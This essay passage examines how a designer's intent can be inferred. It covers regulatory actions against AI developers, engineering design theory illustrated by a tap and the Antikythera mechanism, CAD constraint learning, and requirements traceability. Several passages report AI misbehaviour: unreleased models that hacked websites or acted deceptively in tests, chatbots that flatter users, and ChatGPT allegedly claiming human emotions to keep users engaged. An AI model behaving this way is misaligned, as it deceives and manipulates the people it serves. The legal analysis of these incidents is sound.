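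The FDA amended the rule in 2021 so that it cannot infer that a company intends an unapproved use of an approved device merely because the company knows that doctors use the device that way. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer would not intend to provide diagnoses merely because it learns that users ask for them.

### Deception without intent

Consumer-protection law often requires no proof of intent. Under the policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their decisions. If a company advertises frank advice but its chatbot flatters people, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the chatbot's behaviour. It does not have to establish whether the flattery came from a manager's instruction or from slightly biased raters.

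State laws can work the same way. Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a public statement that a technology is "safe" could create liability even if the company meant it as a description of its priorities, according to Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026). But some provisions depend on a state of mind. For instance, a seller violates one clause of the Texas statute by knowingly withholding information to secure the sale.

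On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, after incidents in which their unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency, which had begun its investigation that summer, confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

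The reported topics do not include reward functions or preference data, and a deception case may not need them. The testimony could provide more evidence of intent than the documents, because executives can explain under oath what they expected a change to achieve and whether they would have made it anyway.

### Has a developer's intent decided a case?

No public enforcement action against an AI developer appears to have depended on what the developer intended. The best-known precedent for proving a deliberate aim in code is Volkswagen's emissions software, which involved cars rather than AI. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that nobody was sued under Texas's intent-based act in its first six months, and that the state's deception law has a lower threshold of proof. In 2024 the attorney general used the deception law to reach a settlement with the healthcare AI company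 Pieces Technologies, which had to disclose how it measured accuracy and document its products' intended purpose.

Texas again relied on other statutes when it sued OpenAI on 23 October 2026. Its petition has one count under the deception law and one under a law protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The state alleges that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human emotions in order to gain users' trust and keep them engaged. Although this allegation includes a purpose, the state can win by proving only the false representation.

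Eight other states had sued OpenAI nine days earlier, also under consumer-protection laws (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). They argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to build trust by being agreeable and engaging, then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and would keep adding safeguards.

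Several of these accusations concern knowledge, which is easier to prove than purpose. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) quotes a statement in which Paxton, the Texas attorney general, attributed a list of harms to OpenAI's pursuit of profit "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". The Florida Attorney General's Office had used almost the same words in its June complaint, so the two passages should not count as independent findings. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If such warnings exist, they could show that OpenAI foresaw harm or was reckless about it, but not that it wanted anyone to be hurt.

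Driscoll observes that the act's instruction to construe its provisions broadly is in tension with its clause on disparate impact, and that courts will have to reconcile them. The first Texas case about a biased system whose developer denies any bad intent will also raise this problem. That case may go to a new attorney general, who won election in November 2026 and has pledged more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

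### Should liability depend on intent?

The best argument for requiring intent is that even a careful developer can release a model with a harmful tendency, and it seems unfair to treat that developer like one that trained the tendency on purpose. Ferraro and Saber note that the Texas test protects companies that violate the law inadvertently.

Driscoll also thinks the Texas act may outlast stricter laws because it forbids conduct rather than prescribing a process. The first version of the bill was modelled partly on Colorado's AI law and would have required impact assessments and bias testing. Legislators dropped those requirements under pressure from industry and the Trump administration. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws that mandate bias testing or compel changes to truthful outputs.

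One argument against requiring intent is that people denied a job or encouraged to harm themselves suffer the same injury whether or not the developer wanted it. An intent test also gives companies a reason not to learn about bad effects, or at least not to record them, because a record that managers knew about a disparity and left it in place could help prove their purpose. The Texas defence for violations found through testing reduces that incentive but probably does not remove it.

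Companies can also shape the written record. Ferraro and Saber advise developers to record their systems' intended purposes to protect themselves against accusations under the act. Such a record is some evidence of intent if engineers wrote it before training and then followed it, but if lawyers wrote it after a complaint, it mostly shows what the company wants a regulator to believe.

Most of these objections matter much less if intent affects the size of the penalty and is not a condition of liability. Florida's ten-count complaint, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), already combines theories that require different states of mind. Besides negligence, they include strict liability, which requires no fault, and fraudulent misrepresentation, which requires that the company knew its statement was false or did not care whether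 it was true. A court could hold OpenAI liable for negligence without deciding what anyone there wanted, and consider the evidence of purpose only when setting the penalty.

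## How can purpose be read from a physical design?

Theories of engineering design describe how designers get from a purpose to a set of parts. An investigator who has a machine but no documents has to work backwards from the parts to the purpose.

### Structure, behaviour and function

The design researcher John Gero and his collaborators describe a designed object by its function (what it is for), its behaviour (what it does), and its structure (its parts and how they fit together). A designer begins with a function, decides what behaviour would achieve it, and chooses a structure that ought to behave that way. She then works out how the structure will behave and compares that with the behaviour she wanted. If the two differ, she can change the structure, accept different behaviour, or give up part of the original function.

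An investigator can usually use physics to work out an object's behaviour from its structure, but no equation derives its function from its behaviour. A turbocharger, for example, uses an engine's exhaust to push extra air into the cylinders. It raises the engine's power, heats the air and whistles. An engineer could calculate all three effects from the drawings, and the calculations would be the same if the maker had built it for the whistle. People recognise the extra power as the purpose because they know what engines are for and have seen other turbochargers. Such background knowledge is scarce when an object is the only one of its kind.

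### Two purposes for one tap

The MIT engineer Nam Suh turned the relation between purposes and parts into an equation. In *Introduction to Axiomatic Design* (Suh, 1996), he writes it as

{FRs} = [A]{DPs}.

The functional requirements (FRs) are the smallest set of independent requirements that captures what a product must do. The design parameters (DPs) are the main physical variables the designer chooses to meet them. The design matrix A records how much each parameter affects each requirement. A design is uncoupled if each parameter affects only its own requirement. Under Suh's first axiom, designers should keep the requirements independent, either by making the design uncoupled or by finding an order in which they can set the parameters one at a time.

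Teachers of the method often use a tap with one valve for hot water and one for cold. Let h and c be the hot and cold flows in litres per minute, and suppose that the hot water is at 60°C and the cold at 10°C. The total flow Q and the temperature T are then

Q = h + c

T = (60h + 10c) / (h + c).

With hot and cold water each flowing at 3 litres a minute, the tap delivers 6 litres a minute at 35°C. Adding 1 litre a minute of either raises the total flow to 7. If the added water is hot, the temperature rises by about 3.6°C, and if it is cold, the temperature falls by the same amount. Each valve affects both flow and temperature, so by Suh's standard the tap is a poor device for controlling them.

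Suppose instead that the designer wanted people to control the amounts of hot and cold water separately. Then the requirements are h and c themselves, each valve affects only one of them, and the same tap is ideal. In *The Faucet Reloaded*, Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017) point out that people in traditional English bathrooms washed by mixing water in a bowl, which is why the hot and cold taps were separate. They also think most users today want warm water and don't mind what the flow is above some minimum. That leaves a single requirement, which people meet by opening one valve far enough and adjusting the other.

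No test of the valves can show which of these purposes the designer intended. Every combination of flow and temperature the tap can deliver corresponds to exactly one combination of hot and cold flows, so a complete record of its behaviour fits both pairs of requirements equally well. Researchers who try to infer an AI model's training objective from its behaviour face a more formal version of the same problem.

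Counting a design's parts does not help much either. According to Suh, an aluminium drinks can has about 12 functional requirements, such as holding pressure, stacking and having a printable surface, but only three parts.

A tap with a lever is more informative, because the lever is meant to be lifted to control flow and moved sideways to control temperature. A designer would have little reason to separate the two movements unless she wanted users to set flow and temperature independently. The tap can still fail to achieve this. When Foley tested his IKEA kitchen tap, which has a similar control, the water at the middle temperature setting was 30.5°C at low flow and 41.0°C at full flow. Hot water in Iceland, where he lives, arrives at 72°C and at about twice the pressure of the cold. IKEA's designers had probably just assumed different plumbing, but anyone who judged the tap only by those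 readings would conclude that they had not cared about independence.

His bathroom tap contains a thermostatic element, and its water stayed between 44.4°C and 44.8°C at every flow rate. There is no obvious reason to fit that element except to keep the temperature steady.

### Counting the teeth of the Antikythera mechanism

The Antikythera mechanism, the geared Greek device that Dennett used as an example of the design stance, is a much harder case. It survives as 82 fragments containing 30 corroded gears, and nobody has found another like it. Researchers have still worked out most of what the rear half did, largely by counting the gears' teeth.

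When one gear drives another, their speeds depend on the numbers of teeth. Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* explains that one turn of a 64-tooth wheel stood for a year and made a 38-tooth wheel turn 64/38 times. The rest of the train to the Moon pointer, as Wright (2025) sets it out in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, gives

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19.

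The Moon goes round the sky 254 times in 19 years, so the pointer would have kept pace with it. The historian Derek de Solla Price first made the connection when he noticed that 127 is half of 254, according to Astronomy's *Dissecting an ancient computer*. The article also describes a wheel with 235 teeth, which seemed to match the 235 lunar months in 19 years. The gear trains that Wright gives include no such wheel, so a count can fit an astronomical cycle and still be wrong.

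Better tooth counts came from X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays. In *Decoding the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006) measured the angles of the surviving tooth tips and looked for the number of evenly spaced teeth that fitted them best. They also found a use for a large wheel at the back that had served no purpose in earlier reconstructions. It has 223 teeth, and eclipses repeat in a very similar pattern every 223 lunar months, a period known as the Saros cycle.

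In their reconstruction, the wheel helps to drive a pointer around a spiral dial, at a rate per year of

64/38 × 53/96 × 27/223 × 188/53 × 30/54 = 940/4237 turns.

Taking a year as 235/19 lunar months, the reconstructed gearing of the Antikythera mechanism turns the pointer exactly four times in 223 months, which matches the four turns of the spiral dial. The 27-tooth wheel in this reconstruction is a guess, but the shaft that would have carried it is visibly broken off. Because 223 is a prime number, no train made only of wheels with fewer than 223 teeth could have produced the same ratio.

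### How much does the number 223 prove?

If the large wheel had no astronomical purpose and its tooth count was equally likely to be any whole number from 200 to 240, the chance of 223 teeth would be 1 in 41. If a maker who wanted the Saros cycle was certain to cut 223 teeth, that count is 41 times as probable with the purpose as without it. This likelihood ratio is the factor by which the count should multiply the odds that the wheel had that purpose.

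A ratio of 41 is too high, because investigators would have been just as impressed by some other numbers in the range, such as 235, the number of lunar months in 19 years, and 239, the number of times the Moon returns to its farthest point from the Earth in a Saros cycle. The result also depends on how accurate the count is and on what numbers a craftsman would otherwise have chosen.

| Assumptions | Chance of the observed count with an astronomical purpose | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
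|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose could only have been the Saros cycle | 1 | 1/41 | 41 |
| Any of the three cycles was equally likely | 1/3 | 1/41 | About 14 |
| As above, but the count could be wrong by two teeth either way | 1/3 | 5/41 | About 2.7 |
| Three cycles and an exact count, but a craftsman with a free choice would pick a prime only one time in 20 | 1/3 | 1/120 | 40 |

The last row allows for the difficulty of dividing a circle into a prime number of equal parts. The range contains six primes, so each would have a 1 in 120 chance. Someone who initially gave an astronomical purpose a 10 per cent chance would raise it to about 60 per cent under the second row's assumptions, but only to 23 per cent under the third's.

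The wheel alone is weak evidence of purpose, but other evidence supports it. Freeth and colleagues established from 48 surviving marks on the spiral dial that it originally had 223 divisions. Some divisions carry the Greek initial for the Moon, the Sun or both, at intervals that match real sequences of eclipses. The number 223 also appears in an inscription on the back door, though this is closer to a written specification than to evidence from structure. *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports that two astronomical cycles can explain the tooth counts of all the surviving gears except one.

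The most persuasive gears may be two with 53 teeth. Their effects cancel out in the train to the eclipse dial, and 53 is an awkward number to cut, so they look like wasted work. The explanation that Freeth and colleagues gave in 2006 involves the Moon's farthest point, which drifts slowly round the sky. Its speed is the difference between the rate at which the Moon circles the sky and the rate at which it returns to that point. In turns per year, this is

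254/19 − (239/223 × 235/19) = 477/4237,

or one turn in just under nine years. Because 477 is 9 × 53, gears that reproduce this speed need a wheel whose count is a multiple of 53. The 223-tooth wheel turns at exactly this speed. Mounted on it are two gears with slightly different centres, joined by a pin in one that slides in a slot in the other. The arrangement makes the Moon pointer speed up and slow down as the real Moon does. An earlier researcher had noticed the pin and slot but rejected the idea that it modelled the Moon.

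### One object, several designers

Freeth and colleagues praised the Antikythera mechanism's "great economy and ingenuity of design". Wright, who has built working models of it, thinks some of the design is surprisingly poor. The train to the Moon pointer could have had one fewer stage, which would have reduced friction and saved the maker work. Two 38-tooth wheels turn at the same speed and do similar jobs, yet one rotates on a fixed stud and the other on a turning shaft. The front and back dials also seem to differ in width, which would have made the wooden case harder to build.

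These oddities make more sense if different people built the mechanism in stages. Wright suggests that it began with only a front dial showing the heavens. A second mechanic then added the lunar pin-and-slot device and the gears to turn it, and somebody later extended those gears to drive the back dials. On this account, the 53-tooth wheel early in the train was a sensible choice when the train turned only the lunar device, but became inconvenient once the train also had to drive the back dials.

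Under this theory, the 223-tooth wheel belongs to the lunar device and would have been in place before there was an eclipse dial. Its maker must have known the Saros cycle, because the calculation of the Moon's drift depends on it, but may not have planned to predict eclipses. The tooth count is therefore much stronger evidence of which cycle the maker used than of what the maker used it for.

Dennett's argument assumed that the mechanism was well designed for its purpose. This is often a reasonable starting assumption, but an investigator who insists on it will tend to explain away features that reveal a change of plan. Wright warns that a single coherent reconstruction of an altered instrument may be impossible.

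### What later reconstructions changed

Reconstructions of the front of the mechanism are much less certain than those of the back, because the planetary gearing is lost. Wright built the first workable reconstruction with pointers for the planets. Researchers then found inscriptions with unexpected numbers for Venus and Saturn. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) concluded that no earlier model fitted all the evidence, and replaced the pointers with rings.

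The number for Venus, 462, suggests that the designer wanted an astronomical rule that could be built with gears. Babylonian astronomers had an accurate rule that Venus completes 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, so a mechanism based on it would need a wheel with 1,151 teeth. The inscription implies a different rule, 289 cycles in 462 years, which is almost equally accurate and uses numbers with small factors (289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11). Those factors make the rule practical for gears, an advantage that an astronomer working on paper would not have needed.

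Other parts of the 2021 model have less support. Freeth and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct physical evidence for the pointer they include for the places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) asks whether the device displayed the planets at all or was instead a calculator for solar and lunar time.

Even a simple count can remain in dispute. In 2006 the outer ring of the front dial seemed to have 365 divisions, one for each day of the Egyptian year. A later analysis suggested 354, the length of twelve lunar months. Wright finds no fault with that analysis but can't see why a designer who knew the length of the year so well would have used so inaccurate a calendar. He raises the possibility that the ring came from another instrument. An investigator who trusts an inferred purpose too much could use this kind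 of argument to dismiss any inconvenient measurement, which is a good reason to report the uncertainty of the count separately, as Dickens and Malin (2024) do in *How Many Days in an Egyptian Year?*

Two accounts of the makers' reasoning can also fit nearly the same marks. In *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (2014), Freeth proposed a new method the makers might have used to place the eclipse predictions. It gives 51 marked months and differs from the previous theory in only one. He preferred it because the older method was too hard to calculate in ancient Greece, and because his own also explained the order of some reference letters. But he had set his method's limits by trial and error to match the surviving marks, so the match is weak evidence that the makers worked that way.

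Knowing what the Antikythera mechanism calculated also does not settle why anyone wanted it. Its triangular teeth make the gears speed up and slow down slightly as they turn. *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2025) reports that Alan Thorndike analysed this error and concluded that the device was mainly an educational display, not a tool for precise prediction.

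### Design intent in computer-aided design

Engineers who use computer-aided design (CAD) software can record some of their intent in the drawing. Suppose a plate is 40 mm wide and has a hole 20 mm from its left edge. The designer may have wanted the hole in the middle, or may have needed it 20 mm from the edge to line up with a bolt. The drawing looks the same either way until someone widens the plate to 60 mm. The hole then moves to 30 mm from the edge if the designer set the software to keep it central, or stays at 20 mm if she fixed its distance from the edge.

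Such instructions are called constraints. They may fix a dimension, or require two lines to stay parallel or a line to stay tangent to a circle. One definition of design intent in this field, quoted in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is "a CAD model's anticipated behavior when altered". This is narrower than what the makers meant the part to do, but it resembles the test of adaptation for goals because a constraint records how the design should respond to future changes.

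Casey and colleagues, at Autodesk Research, trained an AI model to add constraints to two-dimensional sketches. They started with an existing model, Vitruvion, and 2.8 million sketches that people had made in the CAD program Onshape. The model proposed constraints, and the constraint solver in Autodesk Fusion checked them. Training rewarded the model for fixing the position and size of every line and point. It penalised constraints that contradicted one another, were redundant or distorted the sketch. A sketch counted as stable if none of its parts moved to a different cell of a four-by-four grid when the solver applied the constraints.

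| Training | Fully constrained | Stable | Passed all checks at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitruvion without further training | 8.9% | 92.2% | 8.5% |
| Fine-tuning on sketches that passed the checks | 34.2% | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| Repeated retraining on the model's own successful attempts | 71.7% | 85.5% | 64.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, ReMax method | 79.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, RLOO method | 93.1% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

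The improvement is large, but it concerns a precondition for preserving intent. Both versions of the plate could be fully constrained and stable, and the solver would score them equally even though one would put the hole in the wrong place. None of the checks involves changing a dimension and asking the original designer whether the result is right. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's feedback is only a proxy for design intent, and they propose adding explicit intent and human preferences in future work.

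The choice of data widens the gap between the score and the aim. The paper illustrates design intent with a sketch that should stay symmetrical, but leaves symmetry constraints out of the training data to simplify the task. Only 8.27 per cent of the sketches in the original collection were fully constrained, so most of the people who drew them had either not bothered with full constraint or not wanted it. The gap also appears in the ReMax results, where the model fully constrained more sketches than the one retrained on its own successes, but distorted so many that fewer passed all the checks.

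*ReliCAD* (2026) uses a broader concept of design intent that also includes the order in which a designer builds a three-dimensional part and how its features depend on one another. If a designer cuts a hole and positions a second hole relative to it, deleting the first can disrupt the second, but the finished solid's shape wouldn't show this dependency.

### Which features give a purpose away?

A feature is good evidence of a purpose if a designer with that purpose would probably have included it and a designer without that purpose probably would not have. Features that are expensive or difficult to include are more likely to meet the second condition, because people seldom take trouble over something that does nothing for them. Two valves are weak evidence of what a tap's designer wanted, because they are cheap and traditional, as Foley and colleagues observe, and designers with many different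 purposes would include them.

Extra work alone does not show that a feature had a purpose. The unnecessary stage in the Antikythera mechanism's Moon train took extra work, but no purpose anyone has suggested would require it, so it may only reflect inexperience or habit. The 53-tooth wheels took just as much work, but they are better evidence of purpose because hardly any other number of teeth would fit the theory of the Moon's motion.

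By this standard, a language model's general tendency to flatter is poor evidence of what its developer wanted. A model that recommended one obscure supplier, and only to hospital purchasing departments, would be much harder to explain unless somebody wanted that result.

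## What do requirements and design records show about intent?

Many engineering projects keep a list of requirements, and some also record which part of the design is meant to meet each one. Where these records are complete, an investigator can look up what a part was for instead of inferring it from the part's shape.

### Before and after a requirement

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards. Post-specification traceability covers what happens to a requirement in design, code, testing and use after somebody writes it into the specification. Pre-specification traceability covers who asked for the requirement, what they originally said, and how the wishes of several people became one sentence.

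GM's specification of 20 N-cm of torque for turning an ignition key shows the difference. A forward traceability link would lead from that figure to the spring and plunger, and to the test that measured their torque. A backward link would lead to the customers who had complained about stiff switches. An investigator could use the forward link to check whether the switch met its specification, but would need the backward link to learn why GM wanted a key that was easier to turn.

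Gotel and Finkelstein spent a year studying more than 100 practitioners and reviewed over 100 tools. They found that existing tools mainly helped with work done after the specification was written, but most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from the work before it. Most of the evidence about intent also comes from that earlier work. According to the computer scientist Matthias Jarke (1998), links to a requirement's origins document its rationale and its social and political context. He considered a record of who had contributed to a requirement crucial for validating it, especially in highly political settings.

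### Code that answers no requirement

Companies that write software for airliners normally follow the DO-178C standard. For all but the least critical software, it requires them to link system requirements to more detailed software requirements, and those to the source code and tests. The links must work in both directions, so that developers can find requirements they never implemented and code that nobody formally requested.

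Testing provides a second check. Developers write tests from the requirements alone, run them, and measure which parts of the program they exercise. If some code never runs, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may belong to another version of the aircraft and have been deliberately switched off in this one. Code that none of these reasons explains should not be in the program.

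Suppose a reviewer finds code that lowers the volume of a cockpit warning after ten seconds, and no requirement mentions this behavior. The team can delete the code or write a requirement for it. If the new requirement does not follow from a higher-level one, DO-178C calls it a "derived requirement", and the team must explain why it exists and pass it to the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety.

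This process requires somebody to give a reason for unexplained code after it has been written. The programmer who wrote it may have had a different reason, or may have left the company. Complete links therefore show that the team accepts a justification for each piece of code, but not necessarily why it was written.

### Rebuilding missing links

Few other industries are so strict. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) reports that traceability records in industrial projects are often missing, incomplete or out of date. Code written by AI typically has no traceability links, and the paper cites a 2026 survey in which about 66 per cent of developers used AI coding assistants or agents.

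Researchers have built tools that try to recover the links by comparing requirements with code. Suppose that a program has 50 requirements and 200 classes, which are the units that languages such as Java divide code into. There are 10,000 possible links, of which 300 are real. A tool returns 600 links, and 240 of them are right. Then

precision = 240/600 = 40 per cent

recall = 240/300 = 80 per cent

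F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Precision is the share of returned links that are real, recall is the share of real links that the tool returns, and F1 combines the two. Researchers in this field often prefer F2, which gives recall more weight and is about 0.67 here. Accuracy would be misleading, because a tool that rejected all 10,000 links would be right 97 per cent of the time.

A person checking the tool's output reads 600 pairs instead of 10,000, but the tool still misses 60 real links. Those missing links matter a great deal to an auditor looking for code that nobody asked for. Suppose that five of the 200 classes implement no requirement and 100 implement exactly one. After the auditor removes the wrong links, the five classes will have no links, and neither will about 20 of the 100, because the tool misses one real link in five. The auditor will have at least 25 suspicious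 classes, though only five of them implement no requirement.

Early tools measured how many words a requirement and a piece of code shared, usually giving rare words more weight. They worked poorly when a requirement and its code used different terms, a problem that *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) calls vocabulary mismatch. Later tools used neural networks to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings would have similar numbers. Training such a network specifically for traceability requires many links that people have already checked, and few companies can afford to produce them. As *R2Code* (2026) describes, a common recent method retrieves a small set of likely code files and then has a language model judge each one.

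Banerjee and colleagues tested several methods on three Java projects. eTour, a tourism system, has 58 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of a task), 116 code files and 308 true links. iTrust, a healthcare system, has 131 use cases, 226 files and 286 links. Dronology, which controls drones, has 57 requirements, 184 files and 393 links. The language model was the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

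| Method (precision / recall, per cent) | eTour | iTrust | Dronology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network picks the 20 most similar files for each requirement | 21 / 81 | 6 / 53 | 15 / 45 |
| GPT-5 then judges each of those files | 54 / 55 | 31 / 48 | 46 / 24 |
| GPT-5 reads all the code at once | 56 / 61 | 30 / 64 | 44 / 26 |
| GPT-5 reads all the code, with instructions to prefer false links to missed ones | 24 / 87 | 12 / 86 | 18 / 70 |
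| Two copies of GPT-5 argue for and against links under those instructions, and a third decides | 32 / 83 | 15 / 79 | 26 / 50 |

Retrieval limits what the language model can find. In Dronology, 217 of the 393 true links led to files outside the 20 most similar, so GPT-5 never judged them. Reading all the code removes that limit, but GPT-5 found most of Dronology's links only when the instructions favoured false positives. It then returned 274 right links and 1,225 wrong ones. The debates had the best average F2, at about 0.5.

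Newer models may well do better, but some of the difficulty lies in the projects themselves. One eTour use case describes how a tourist leaves feedback about a site, and six files help implement it. One of these files never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments. In another, only 30 of the 281 lines concern the visit, and the rest are unrelated. Some of eTour's comments are also mistranslated from Italian, and one describes the opposite of what the code does. A language model that relies on comments to infer the code's purpose can go wrong in such cases.

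Scores are much higher for the easier task of checking links between requests from stakeholders, including automotive suppliers' customers, and the resulting system requirements. *ReqToCode* (2026) reports that a system called TVR did this with 98.87 per cent accuracy. According to *TVR* (2025), the system shows a language model similar pairs that engineers have already judged. These links are closer to what people wanted than links to code are, but they only connect requirements that somebody had already written down.

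A rebuilt link is also weaker evidence of intent than an original one. An engineer who records a link while writing code is stating what the code is for. A tool that later finds the same link shows only that the code appears to serve the requirement, which could also be true of code written for another reason.

### Recording the reasons

Even an original link shows only which requirement a part addresses, not why the engineers chose that part over another. There have been several attempts to get engineers to write down this design rationale, including the options they rejected.

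In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which organises a discussion into issues, possible positions on each issue, and arguments for and against each position. In 1991, Allan MacLean and colleagues introduced Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), which compares the options for each decision against a common set of criteria. IBIS notes can record a discussion as it happens, including dead ends, whereas a QOC diagram is a tidied account of the choices, which designers may draw up later. Many software teams now write architecture decision records, a format that Michael Nygard proposed in 2011. These are short notes stored with the code. If the team changes a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

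| Method | What it captures | How a team might record the choice of a chatbot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| IBIS | Issues, positions, arguments | Issue: what should training reward? Position: users' ratings. Objection: users may give flattery high ratings. |
| QOC | Questions, options, criteria | Users' ratings do well on cost and retention but badly on accuracy. Experts' ratings do the reverse. |
| Decision record | Context, decision, status, consequences | We will use users' ratings, because expert review would delay the release. We expect more agreeable answers. |

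Such records can show the alternatives and how much each expected effect mattered at the time, which is much of what the counterfactual tests of intention require. Suppose a team's QOC diagram scores experts' ratings as more accurate than users' ratings and no more expensive, but the team chooses users' ratings because it expects them to keep more people on the service. The team would have chosen experts' ratings without the expected effect on retention, so it intended to raise retention. If the diagram does not mention retention, an auditor cannot tell whether the team overlooked it or deliberately left it out. Nygard's original format is less useful because it has no separate section for rejected options, although some later templates add one.

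Most engineers agree that rationale is worth recording. In a survey of 81 practitioners that Antony Tang and colleagues published in 2006, respondents recognised its importance and often used it in their own reasoning, but they also reported barriers to documenting it. Gotel and Finkelstein's study, which dealt with the origins of requirements, suggests what some of those barriers are:

- Organisations treat the records as an optional extra, so they allocate too little time and too few people to keeping them.
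- The work involved is out of proportion to the benefit for those who do it.
- Interest falls once the specification has been formally signed off.
- Some of the knowledge is tacit, and a company that cares mainly about deliverables may discourage people from collecting it.
- Nobody can predict exactly what later readers will want to know.

People who need the information therefore often have to ask someone who was there. This works only while that person is available and remembers, and a developer under investigation has reasons to remember selectively.

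### A tidier process than the real one

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements argue that no software project has ever proceeded in an orderly way from requirements to finished code. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Halfway through, engineers discover details that invalidate earlier decisions, and then try to save as much of their work as they can. They reuse software from other projects because it is cheaper, and sometimes they take on a project to try out a favourite idea.

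Parnas and Clements nevertheless advise engineers to write the documents they would have written if they had worked rationally. When the design changes, the team should revise every affected document as though the change had been in the original design. They compare this with mathematics, where a published proof is usually much neater than the first one found, because readers want to know why the theorem is true and don't need to know how it was discovered.

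This is good advice for people who maintain software, but following it can remove the record of discovery that someone investigating intent needs. If GM had followed the advice after accepting the weak Cobalt switch, it would have changed the specified torque from 20 N-cm to about 10, and investigators would have found a switch that matched its specification. Evidence that a design started from a favourite idea could disappear in the same way, because the finished document would derive the idea from the requirements.

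Parnas and Clements make one exception to the tidying by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for considering it and for rejecting it. Under that policy, GM's documents would still have included the stiffer switch and the company's reasons for giving it up.

An idealised document can still be good evidence of what a team agreed its product should do, especially if engineers worked from it. Parnas and Clements describe a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, an American naval attack aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers were still using the document to choose their tests, and maintainers used it to decide what they could change. If a developer's staff rely on a document in this way, they have a practical reason to keep it accurate. Parnas and Clements think a document that nobody used before its publication will always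 be poor.

The same document is much weaker evidence of why the team made its choices, or of what it wanted at first. An auditor can check whether the stated reasons were available when the team made the decision. If a document uses test results from June to justify a choice made in March, somebody added that justification later. The results may show that the choice was good, but they cannot have been the reason for it. Earlier drafts would also help, as a program's commit history can.

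### What could a link mean for learned behaviour?

In a conventional program, a traceability link can lead to particular lines of code, but a trained neural network has no equivalent because nobody wrote its weights. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, identifies this as a gap in current certification. The committee says the low-level design "developed by the machine" cannot be traced directly to functional needs.

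*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to determinism, arguing that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output. It also quotes an earlier aviation report's description of the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The point about determinism is not very convincing, because a network with fixed weights can give the same output every time and its engineers would still be unable to say which weights implement which requirement. The statistical point is more important. Training makes the required behaviour more likely across many examples, but no single step puts it into the network.

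The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) links requirements to data and tests. In a 2026 conference paper, EASA says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. Its March 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, explains how a developer might document this process.

Suppose that a company is training a network to find runways in images from an aircraft's camera, and one requirement is that it must work in rain. Under the guidance from EASA, the company would do the following:

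1. Define the conditions in which the network must work, such as ranges of brightness and types of weather, and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system will operate.
2. Set requirements for the data, including where it comes from, how accurately people label it and how well it represents those conditions.
3. Keep track of the data from its origin through every stage of processing.
4. Keep separate sets of data for training, for validation during development and for the final test, and verify the network against its requirements.

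An auditor could then follow the rain requirement to particular images, labelling instructions and test results. If the network failed in rain and the training data contained hardly any wet runways, the auditor would know that the company had wanted the network to work in rain but had not given it enough examples. The auditor could not tell from the network alone whether the company had ever cared about rain.

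Some choices engineers may make, such as discarding blurred images while preparing the data, will not follow from any higher-level requirement. EASA treats the resulting requirements as derived requirements, as DO-178C does. The developer must validate them, determine whether they affect safety, and pass them to the people responsible for the wider system. Records of derived requirements could be especially useful to an auditor because they concern choices that the original requirements do not explain.

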